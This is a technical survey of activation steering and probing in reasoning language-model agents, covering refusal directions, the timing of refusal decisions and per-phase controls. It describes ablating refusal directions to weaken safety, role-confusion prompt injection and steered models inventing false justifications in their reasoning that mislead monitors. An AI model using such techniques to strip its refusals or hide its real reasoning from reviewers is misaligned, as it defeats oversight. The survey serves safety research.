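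Separate controls are also harder to calibrate. If a developer considers five layers and four doses for one steering vector, there are 20 settings to test. Three separate controls need 60 tests if each can be tuned alone, but together they have 20³, or 8,000, possible combinations. Tuning each control alone can miss interactions like the one in Phi 4 14B, where a good answer adapter did poorly when a different adapter had been used for the reasoning.

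The safety of the answer may also depend directly on the reasoning. *ACTR* (2026) identified neurons in Qwen3-8B that seem to carry safety information from the reasoning to the answer. Disabling them raised the success rate of attacks by 6 and 16 percentage points on two multilingual tests, while disabling similar numbers of random neurons changed it by less than half a point. Disabling the identified neurons also reduced the model's attention to its reasoning as it wrote the answer. A developer who adjusts the reasoning for privacy or readability therefore has to retest the safety of the answers, even if the answer control has not changed.

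### The missing three-phase comparison

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that steers reasoning, tool calls and answers separately on the same agent tasks. The closest is a method for models that examine images, described in *Viscot-steer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a model trained to reason about a picture, call a zoom tool with the coordinates of a region, and then answer. They gave it 1,000 questions with three versions of the prompt. One asked for both reasoning and zooming, one left out the reasoning, and one left out the zooming. The differences in average activations between the versions gave a reasoning vector and a zoom vector.

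They added the first vector to other models while those models wrote their reasoning, and the second while they wrote the coordinates. They left the answer unsteered. On V*, a test of small details in large images, accuracy was:

| Steering | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| One combined vector | 88.5% | 70.2% |
| Both vectors at every generated token | 85.3% | 62.3% |
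| Each vector in its own phase | 92.7% | 72.3% |

The last two rows are the best direct evidence for a phase mask so far. The vectors helped when each acted only in its own phase and did harm when both acted throughout. However, the version without a mask also steered the answer and applied both vectors to every token, so part of the harm may have come from too much steering. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the reasoning vector alone reached 92.2%, so the zoom vector could add little.

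On another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two vectors had clearly different effects. The zoom vector increased the overlap between the chosen region and the correct one from 0.31 to 0.34 and barely changed response length. The reasoning vector lengthened the response from 99 to 161 tokens and slightly reduced the overlap. Each vector alone raised accuracy from 76% to 86%, and together they raised it to 94%.

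These gains required tuning for each model and type of task. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the best layer for the zoom vector was 6, 9 or 15, depending on the test. Steering also made each token take 9% longer to generate. The method improves perception and reasoning, but the experiments did not cover harmful calls, refusals or private data.

Broader tests of steering do not fill the gap. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates control of reasoning, tool use and safety, but as separate tasks. No single method won on all of them. In Qwen3-8B, a vector from a trained classifier raised accuracy in mathematics from 81% to 84% but did not improve recognition of unsafe actions. Another method raised accuracy on that task from 37% to 48%. Better first decisions also did not ensure later success. One steering method made slightly more correct first tool choices than a prompt did (42% against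 40.5%) but completed the follow-up call less often (16% against 24.5%).

A proper comparison could use two versions of the Harlow task, one with the client's address and one with a stranger's. Researchers could take one vector at a fixed strength and test all eight combinations of steering or not steering the reasoning, tool calls and final answer. They could run each combination on the same requests and count wrong emails, completed legitimate emails, misleading answers and how often a monitor reading the reasoning predicted the tool call. Repeating the runs with a separate vector measured in each phase would show whether the agent needs different vectors or only a different choice of which phases to steer.

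## Whether models represent the phases differently

A developer needs a separate vector for each phase only if the model represents harm or refusal differently from one phase to the next. Activations are bound to differ between phases because reasoning, tool calls and answers follow different markers and contain different kinds of text, so a difference in activations alone doesn't show that the model represents harm or refusal differently in each. A probe could tell reasoning from tool calls perfectly just by detecting the curly brackets in the calls.

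Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an example of this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 750 problems from three collections, each meant to test a different kind of reasoning, and a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations identified the kind with 100% accuracy. When they removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the source collection, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance. This drop was partly inevitable, because each kind of reasoning came from only one collection, so removing the source removed the kind as well. In a more informative test, steering the model from one kind of reasoning toward another had no significantly greater effect than steering it in random directions.

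Some information about phase remains detectable when the format changes. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), probes trained at markers such as "Step 2" could also identify the step in freely written solutions, with an accuracy of at least 84% at the best layer. But a model can represent its progress through a problem and still represent harmfulness the same way at every step.

### A constant offset or a new direction

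A simple formula separates the possibilities. Suppose the activation in phase p is

h = b_p + s·v_p

where s is how strongly a concept such as harmfulness is present, v_p is the direction that encodes it in that phase, and b_p is everything else that the phase contributes. If the phase changes only b_p, it adds a constant offset. The offset cancels out when researchers subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, so they get the same vector in every phase. *Representation Surgery* (2024) supplies some theory for this case. The best affine way to match one group's average activation to another's, measured by squared distance, is to add the difference between the two averages.

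Suppose the average activation is (1, 2) for harmless reasoning and (4, 2) for harmful reasoning, and tool calls add (3, 1) to each. The averages for tool calls are then (4, 3) and (7, 3). The difference between harmful and harmless is (3, 0) in both phases, so one steering vector works for both.

Other controls can still fail. A probe that flags any activation whose first number is above 2.5 would separate the two averages in reasoning but flag the average harmless tool call. Ablation would set the first number to 0, which is 1 below the harmless average in reasoning and 4 below it in tool calls. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, avoid this problem by treating refusal as a baseline plus a direction. Their method controlled refusal in ten models and worked where ablation alone made the output incoherent. In the toy example, a developer could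 use the same direction in both phases but would need a different baseline for each.

The phase might instead change v_p, the direction itself. Suppose later layers detect harmfulness along a direction r_p of length one. Adding a vector v̂, also of length one, at dose a then changes what they detect by

effect = a·(v̂·r_p) = a·cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.8, the effect is 80% of the intended one. If it is 0.2, the effect is only 20%. This is a first-order estimate, because later layers do not respond in exact proportion to the dose.

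A larger dose can make up the difference, but it also pushes harder in unrelated directions. At a cosine of 0.8, the developer needs 1.25 times the original dose, and the unwanted part of the push is 0.75 times that original dose. At a cosine of 0.2, the developer needs five times the original dose, and the unwanted part is 4.9 times the original, which could easily ruin the text. Two directions with a cosine of 0.2 are therefore poor substitutes for each other, even though they are clearly related. Two random directions in a space of 2,880 dimensions, the size used by gpt-oss, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

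The value of s can also change, for instance when a refusal score rises and falls during the reasoning. A weak score may mean only that the model is not close to refusing at that point.

### Role probes

Researchers can measure the effect of a tag alone by keeping the text the same. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, did this with what they call role probes:

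1. They took 250 passages of ordinary text, each 1,024 tokens long, from collections used to train language models.
2. They placed every passage under five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant (the final answer) and tool (the results that a tool returns).
3. They recorded the activations of the passage's tokens and left out those of the tags themselves.
4. At each layer, they trained a probe to identify the tag. It gives each role a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%.

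They also added random filler text so that the probe could not recognize a role by its position in the conversation. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the effect of the tags.

They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes. The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b received an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation under a user tag. Although the probes had learned from tags alone, they responded mainly to how the text was written.

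The same pattern appeared in four models and 200 conversations. The table shows the scores for messages that people had written, first under the correct user tag and then under a tool tag:

| Model | User score, user tag | User score, tool tag | Tool score, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
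| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

A tool tag affected the models' own answers even less, with assistant scores of 85% to 98%. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags act "only as weak offsets" compared with style.

This creates a security risk because outside text can sometimes gain the trust meant for another source by resembling it. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, injected instructions with the lowest user scores succeeded 2% of the time, while those with the highest succeeded 70% of the time. Outside text could therefore fool a probe that infers the phase from activations, so a phase-selective control should instead take the phase from the harness's record of who wrote each token.

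However, role probes don't answer the main question, because they measure how a model represents roles and don't show whether harmfulness has the same direction in each role. They also have no category for the tool calls a model writes, since the tool tag covers only the results of those calls.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested role probes again, alongside four other methods. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls on each of two models, and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random control. Chance is 0.5. They adapted the role probe to measure how much the outside text resembled a system message, so this was not an exact replication. PIShield, one of the other methods, trains a probe to recognize injected instructions:

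| Method and model | All attacks | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe was better at detecting successful attacks, and PIShield was better at detecting failed ones. A model may represent an attack clearly and still resist it, so recognizing an attack seems to be separate from being influenced by it. These are associations, and differences in wording or length could partly explain them. Gupta and Tembey had also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, so the results do not show how the methods would perform on a natural mix of attacks.

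### Evidence on the direction itself

Studies of ordinary concepts suggest that context does more than shift every activation by the same amount. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and then in sentences about, for example, the feelings each word evokes. They measured how each word's activation moved in models that had no chat training. A constant offset would have moved every word identically, but a typical word moved in a direction roughly 38 to 50 degrees from the average, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. The words therefore shared part of their movement, but the differences between them also changed.

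Hu and colleagues regard steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that leaves out part of this structure. Abstract words deviated more from the average direction than concrete words did, which is a reason for caution about using a single vector for a concept like harm. But moving from one sentence to another is a much smaller change than moving from reasoning to a tool call, and Hu and colleagues did not steer the models in this study.

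A conversation can cause larger changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start can later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while the representations of generic facts mostly stayed the same. The direction for "factual" may have changed, or it may have kept its meaning while the model came to treat different statements as true. In the second case only s has changed, and the same vector could still work.

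Other results favor a shared encoding. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models trained to hold one of five hidden concepts. Probes trained in one condition could identify the concept in many others, including one in which the model was thinking. Yang and colleagues also steered with each of their two refusal vectors while keeping the original reasoning. The vector from the end of the instruction reversed 39% of refusals, and the one from the end of the reasoning reversed 43%. The vectors may be nearly the same, but quite different vectors could also have similar effects, and the experiment did not compare their directions.

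The strongest sign that models represent reasoning and answers differently comes from *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on every sentence of a response, including the reasoning, to predict how likely the model was to refuse, flatter the user or show some other behavior. These probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers did worse on all six behaviors, though the gap narrowed toward the end of the reasoning. The researchers conclude that models have separate features for behavior already in the text and behavior still to come.

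A constant offset could explain some of this gap. If the reasoning shifted all the scores up or down, a probe trained on answers would give wrong probabilities even if its direction were still correct. Such a shift could affect both of the study's measures, average error and accuracy at a 50% cutoff. AUROC would be a better measure here because it depends only on how the probe ranks the cases.

There is also evidence that models use partly separate harm-related neurons in chat and in tool use, but the two differ in context as well as phase.

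### Harm and refusal during a turn

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tracked a probe's harmfulness score through the prompt and reasoning in seven reasoning models to predict whether the response would be harmful. The average scores for safe and harmful responses began to separate where the prompt ended and the reasoning began. At that point, the average score dropped if the model went on to give a safe response. An offset common to all reasoning cannot explain the separation, because it would have moved both averages equally.

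Scores for single tokens were erratic, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.925 for probes that combined the strongest signals from all the tokens. Probes could therefore be less accurate on short tool calls, which have few tokens to combine.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested whether a probe has to be trained on reasoning. They trained one version on the models' prompts and reasoning, and another on texts placed in a prompt asking whether the text was harmful. In the five Llama and Qwen models, the version trained without reasoning did almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.966 compared with 0.957 to 0.972. In the two Gemma models it did clearly worse, at 0.86 and 0.82 compared with 0.96 and 0.93. The direction for harmfulness may carry over from prompt to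 reasoning better in some models than in others. However, the probes used the prompt and the reasoning together, so some of their success may have come from the prompt.

In 3% to 12% of cases, the written reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. The probes caught only about 40% of these at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They scored only the text before the response, so the results do not show whether the same direction still works in the response itself.

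In a small medical study, *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-27B's activations while it read requests with its activations while it answered them. They gave it 20 unsafe requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless medical questions. A second model, called a verbalizer, translated the activations at each token into words, and a third labeled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

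Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with 6. While it was reading, safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it refused, all 6 it complied with, and none of the harmless questions. Signs of refusal appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14 refused requests. During the answer, they appeared for all 14 and for none of the 6 it complied with.

These results suggest that concern and refusal are separate, and that refusal forms mostly while the model is writing. A refusal probe that gives low scores while the model is reading might therefore be working correctly. However, the sample was small, and the model wrote no separate reasoning. The verbalizer may also have added details that were not in the activations.

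### How to test for a change in encoding

Most of this evidence is correlational. Ye and colleagues went further and rewrote injected text in a plainer style, which lowered both its role scores and the success of the attacks. But rewriting changes many things about a text, and they did not alter the role representation directly. The steering results from Yang and colleagues are causal, but they cover only refusal in chat.

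For a decisive test, researchers could measure a vector in the reasoning, the tool call and the answer, using many pairs of tasks like the two versions of the Harlow email, and then apply each vector in all three phases. To allow for noise, they would measure each vector twice, on separate halves of the pairs. If two measurements from the same phase have a cosine of 0.9, and measurements from different phases have a cosine of 0.72, the best estimate of the true cosine between the phases' vectors is 0.72/0.9, or 0.8.

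They would then apply each of the three vectors in each phase at several doses, with random vectors of the same length as a control. They would have to keep the text before the steered phase fixed so that earlier changes could not carry over. If the reasoning vector prevented wrong emails as effectively as the tool-call vector when each was applied during the tool call, one vector would be enough for those two phases. If it worked only at a somewhat higher dose, the developer could adjust the dose. If it failed at every dose that left the text coherent, but the tool-call vector succeeded, the developer would need separate vectors.

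## When the decision to refuse or act is made

A steering vector with the right direction can still be applied too late to change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has already decided to email the Harlow file to a stranger by the time it has read the request. Steering its reasoning might then change only how it explains the email. If the agent instead chooses the recipient while it reasons, a check at the end of the prompt might be too early to detect a problem.

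Researchers have looked for the moment of decision in three ways. Some train a probe to predict the outcome from earlier activations, which shows that a signal is readable. Others interrupt the model and make it act or answer at once. This reveals its current preference, and repeated interruptions show whether that preference is stable. A third group changes the activations or the text at some point to test whether that point affects the outcome. A readable signal need not be a decision. For example, a request marked "urgent" might make the agent less likely to check the address, and a probe could detect the urgency long before the model had settled on a recipient.

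### Tool calls predicted before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which mix requests that call for a tool with requests that don't, for example because no suitable tool is available. Just before the reasoning began, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Performance dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

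They then built a tool-call vector from the difference in average activations at the same position. In each test they steered 100 requests that had all led to a call, or 100 that had all led to none. The table shows how often the strongest dose reversed the outcome:

| Model and benchmark | Call changed to no call | No call changed to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
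| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no outcomes, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. The original vector came from the moment before the reasoning, but it acted on the prompt and on every token the model generated, so the experiment doesn't show that this moment is decisive. The vector worked less well with reasoning off, even though it still acted on the whole prompt. This suggests that much of its effect built up during the reasoning.

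When steering changed the outcome, the reasoning usually changed to fit it. Two language models compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify the call. In the other five, it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. For example, one user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool controlled the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model found a reason to set the volume to 100.

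Steering away from tool calls more often produced hesitation. When a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the steered model repeatedly noted in its reasoning that the state was missing, then decided to ask for more details instead of searching. If a developer used such a vector to block the Harlow email, the agent might invent a reason for stopping, which would mislead a reviewer who read only the reasoning.

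Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar behavior in five chat models that reasoned step by step before answering questions with two options. Steering along a probe's direction changed answers more often than steering with random vectors of the same length. To support its new answer, one model wrote that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But when they repeated the test on a reasoning model, few answers changed with either kind of vector.

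The probes worked best on the tasks where reasoning helped least. On logic problems, where reasoning improved accuracy the most, their AUROC before the reasoning was only 0.69 to 0.88, compared with about 0.99 or higher on questions about anachronisms. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on the anachronism questions with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of the answers it had originally got right. Reasoning can therefore change an answer even when a probe could predict it almost perfectly beforehand.

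### Refusals that depend on the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how much a refusal depends on the reasoning a model happens to write. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks and added 500 more borderline ones for this comparison. Each of four models wrote five separate pieces of reasoning per prompt, then five answers after each piece. One of the four, gpt-oss-20b, also scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

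They calculated the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt, and then the average standard deviation within each group of five answers that shared the same reasoning. If one piece of reasoning always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 for the prompt but 0 once the reasoning was fixed. The averages were:

| Model | Prompt fixed | Prompt and reasoning fixed |
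|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The small group sizes could account for part of the drop. If one answer in 25 differed from the rest by chance, the two figures would be 0.20 and 0.08 even if the reasoning had no effect. Chance is a much poorer explanation for the near-total drop in gpt-oss-20b, or for individual prompts on which the outcome depended entirely on the reasoning. For example, on a request about identity theft, three of the Llama model's pieces of reasoning always led to refusal and the other two always led to full compliance.

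To find where the outcome became fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts like this one, where different reasoning led to different outcomes. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish the reasoning and answer ten times from each point. They averaged the results over 32 prompts per model. In the Llama model, the outcomes usually stopped varying early in the reasoning, often after a single sentence, while in gpt-oss-20b they converged gradually.

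Small differences in the Llama model's opening sentence could determine whether it complied. The average compliance score was 0.98 when the reasoning began with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might commit identity theft, and 0 when it began with the model noting that someone was asking how to do so. The same two sentences gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the Qwen-7B model, which had learned from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning may pick up these associations between openings and compliance. But gpt-oss-20b is also larger than the Llama model, so the difference between them may not come from training.

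Yamaguchi and colleagues also ablated refusal directions taken from the reasoning and from the end of the prompt. The table shows the average compliance score on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused:

| Model | Direction from the reasoning | Direction from the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 0.82 |
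| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Ablation weakened refusal in every model, but it did so less reliably than in the chat models of 2024 and impaired performance more. Scores on difficult reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value. With the end-of-prompt direction ablated, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish its reasoning 40% of the time, compared with 2% without ablation. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, so fairly different vectors can both weaken refusal. These results don't show when the models decide whether to refuse, because the ablation acted on every token.

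### The refusal valley

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the role of reasoning. They gave four models thousands of harmful and harmless requests and compared the activations of responses that ended in refusal with those of responses that ended in compliance. At each relative position t in the reasoning, they measured how well the two groups separated:

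J(t) = (distance between the group averages)² / variance within the groups

In all four models, J was high at the first reasoning token, lower through the middle and high again at the end, a pattern called the refusal valley. A low J in the middle doesn't necessarily mean that the model is undecided, because J is the squared distance between the groups' averages divided by the variance within the groups. If the averages are 3 apart and the variance is 1, J is 9. If the variance rises to 9 because the reasoning now covers many different subjects, J falls to 1, although the averages are just as far apart.

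A probe on the first reasoning token predicted refusal or compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Predictions based only on which token it was were close to chance in most models. The probe was therefore not merely recognizing the token, but it may have been detecting how harmful the request sounded. The signal appeared mainly in the last few tokens of the prompt.

Ri and colleagues then looked at preferences. They cut each piece of reasoning after its first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and sampled eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, the disagreement is

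disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

The disagreement score is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning and fell further as the reasoning continued. Answers generated from the same point in the reasoning therefore mostly agreed with one another, but they may not have agreed with the answer given after the full reasoning, since a model could consistently refuse at 20% and consistently comply at 100%.

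Such reversals seem uncommon when models are compared with reasoning on and off. Reasoning left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it did change outcomes, no model both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. Three models complied more often with harmful and harmless requests alike, while gpt-oss-20b refused both more often.

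Apparent deliberation also had little effect. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning samples contained at least one swing between sentences that favored refusal and sentences that favored compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers before each swing and 100 after it, and found no significant change for 71% to 92% of the swings. In about three quarters of cases, at least 95% of the answers sampled before the swing already agreed on whether to refuse or comply. The few swings that did change the answers almost always moved them toward the side that the new sentences favored.

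If early text largely determines the outcome, a safety reminder inserted there should be effective, and Ghosal and colleagues found that SafeThink's early corrections were. But when Ri and colleagues tested three other methods that insert reminders, safety gains usually came with more refusals of harmless requests. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reminder at the start of the reasoning reduced compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31% and raised refusal of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. An accounting firm's agent given such a reminder might leak less but also refuse to send many more harmless emails.

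### The refusal cliff

In other models, the most important change comes at the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary replies, and used it to score every token of the prompt and reasoning. In reasoning models with weak safety training, including the two DeepSeek models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the refusal score rose and stayed high through most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and the model complied. Models with better safety training, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

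Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe may have learned to detect harmful subjects instead, because all the refusals in its training data were responses to harmful requests and all the ordinary replies came from harmless conversations. If so, the high score shows that the model recognized the harm, and it may never have intended to refuse. In the medical study of Gemma, the model similarly showed signs of concern while reading every unsafe request it later complied with.

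The valley and the cliff are compatible because they are patterns in different measurements. Suppose responses that end in refusal and those that end in compliance both have a refusal score of 0.9 during the reasoning. If the score then falls to 0.2 only in those that end in compliance, the average score falls while the separation between the two groups rises. At the same point, Ri and colleagues would record the rise in separation as the end of a valley, and Yin and colleagues would record the fall in the average score as a cliff.

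Yin and colleagues traced the drop to some of the model's attention heads, the units within an attention layer that carry information from earlier tokens. They applied the probe to each head's contribution at the drop and found that a small share of heads, mostly in later layers, lowered the score. Switching off 3% of heads reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10%, which is causal evidence that these heads matter. However, the heads may also do useful work, other parts of the model can compensate for their loss, and standard software for running models doesn't support switching heads off.

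Their more practical remedy, Cliff-as-a-Judge, uses the drop to choose training examples. Each example gets the score

misalignment = highest refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score at the end

An example that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7, and the method trains on those with the highest scores. Yin and colleagues compared it with training on all 40,000 examples and on a selection made by a safety model:

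| Training examples | Successful attacks, Llama-8B | Successful attacks, Qwen-7B | General knowledge, Llama-8B | General knowledge, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 40.8% | 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

The 700 selected examples brought most of the full dataset's safety gain and preserved more general knowledge. The full dataset had a clearer advantage on a harder set of attacks, where 1% to 2% succeeded, compared with 6% for the 700 examples. There was no comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much the selection itself helped.

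Yin and colleagues also tried ending the reasoning early, which made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. But this would hurt the performance of an agent that needs its reasoning to complete a task.

### How the findings fit together

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two sets of results for gpt-oss-20b. Ri and colleagues could predict the model's refusals from the first reasoning token, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that its outcomes converged gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. These prompts are unusual, because on most others the model gave nearly the same outcome every time. A probe can do well overall by getting the easy, consistent prompts right, even if it can't predict outcomes on the hard, mixed ones.

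Difficulty also matters outside safety. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy factual questions, a probe could read the final answer long before a monitor could infer it from the text. On hard science questions that required several steps, the paper found genuine reasoning. An agent may therefore settle on a familiar action at once but work out an unfamiliar one while reasoning.

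Training can change when the same model makes its decision. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 of a classifier given only the text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.98. They then trained the same model to give its decision directly. With reasoning off, a probe on the prompt reached 0.997, while the text classifier reached 0.62.

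Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's *refusals* were highly predictable before it reasoned. The contrast suggests that the timing of a decision depends on its type as well as on the model. Safety training gives a model extensive practice at recognizing requests to refuse, but the model may have had less practice at judging when to join a conversation. However, only Mendi and Bent compared their probe with a classifier that read the whole input, so part of the difference may come from the method.

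In one study, cutting a model's reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The disruption itself pushed the model toward what it did without reasoning, which was to speak almost every time. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning moved decisions back toward normal, so the content had some influence. Without a filler comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of the disruption for a change of preference.

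A model's preference can also keep changing after a probe can read the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that during step-by-step calculation, the answer a model favored changed considerably and usually became stably correct only near the end. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents navigated a simple grid, their preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

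Late signals also need careful interpretation, because by the end of the reasoning a probe may only detect a decision that the model has already written down. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates signals about the final answer from signals that the model is about to state one. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) classifies each sentence by whether the model has no guess yet, an intermediate guess or its final guess. A similar probe could help a developer decide when to apply a control, but only if intervening at the detected moment changes what the agent does.

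### An experiment to separate signal, preference and cause

Researchers could apply all three tests to the same agent at the same points in its turn. They could use pairs of Harlow tasks in which the agent sometimes chooses the client's address and sometimes a stranger's, and measure at the end of the prompt, after each tenth of the reasoning, and just before the agent writes the address.

They would train a probe at each point to test for a readable signal, and compare the probe with a classifier that reads the same text. They would find the agent's preference by stopping it at each point, having it write the call several times, and comparing the addresses in those calls with the one it chooses after its full reasoning. They would use neutral filler to measure how much the interruption itself matters.

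To test for a causal role, they would steer only a few tokens around each point and let the agent continue without steering. The effect at point t would be

effect(t) = P(wrong address with the steering vector at t) − P(wrong address with a random vector at t)

A negative value means that the steering prevents wrong emails. Researchers would run each test twice, once with the agent free to write new reasoning and once with the rest of the original reasoning held fixed. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison for refusal in chat.

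The point at which steering stops working is better evidence of when the agent decides than an effect at the end of the prompt, because an early change could also work by redirecting the reasoning that follows. If steering prevents wrong emails at the end of the prompt but has no effect from the first tenth of the reasoning onward, a control at the tool call would have to block the email, since it could no longer change the agent's choice. If steering still works just before the agent writes the address, the developer can wait for the stronger signal there without intervening in the reasoning.

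## Whether a change in one phase carries into the next

A control that changes the agent's reasoning about the Harlow file and then switches off can still affect the email call, through either the written reasoning or the stored activations. A reviewer who reads the reasoning would miss a change that survives only in the activations.

### Refusal with and without the original reasoning

The refusal experiment by Yang and colleagues on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also included runs in which the model kept its original reasoning or had none. The table shows the share of the 100 refusals that turned into compliance, with the results already described in the last row:

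| Reasoning in context | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| The original reasoning | 0% | 39% |
| None | Not tested | 70% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | 48% | 94% |

In the first row the text never changes, so the 39% comes from steering alone. But steering acted on every token, so the 39% combines the effect of altered activations at earlier tokens with steering's direct effect on the answer. The 48% comes from the text alone. In the right-hand column, where steering stays on, letting the model rewrite its reasoning raised the rate by 55 points.

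The 70% is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues take the rise from 39% to 70% as evidence that the original reasoning was maintaining the refusal. But a reasoning model may refuse less often whenever it skips its reasoning, and without a run that skips the reasoning with no steering, it is unclear how much of the 70% is due to steering.

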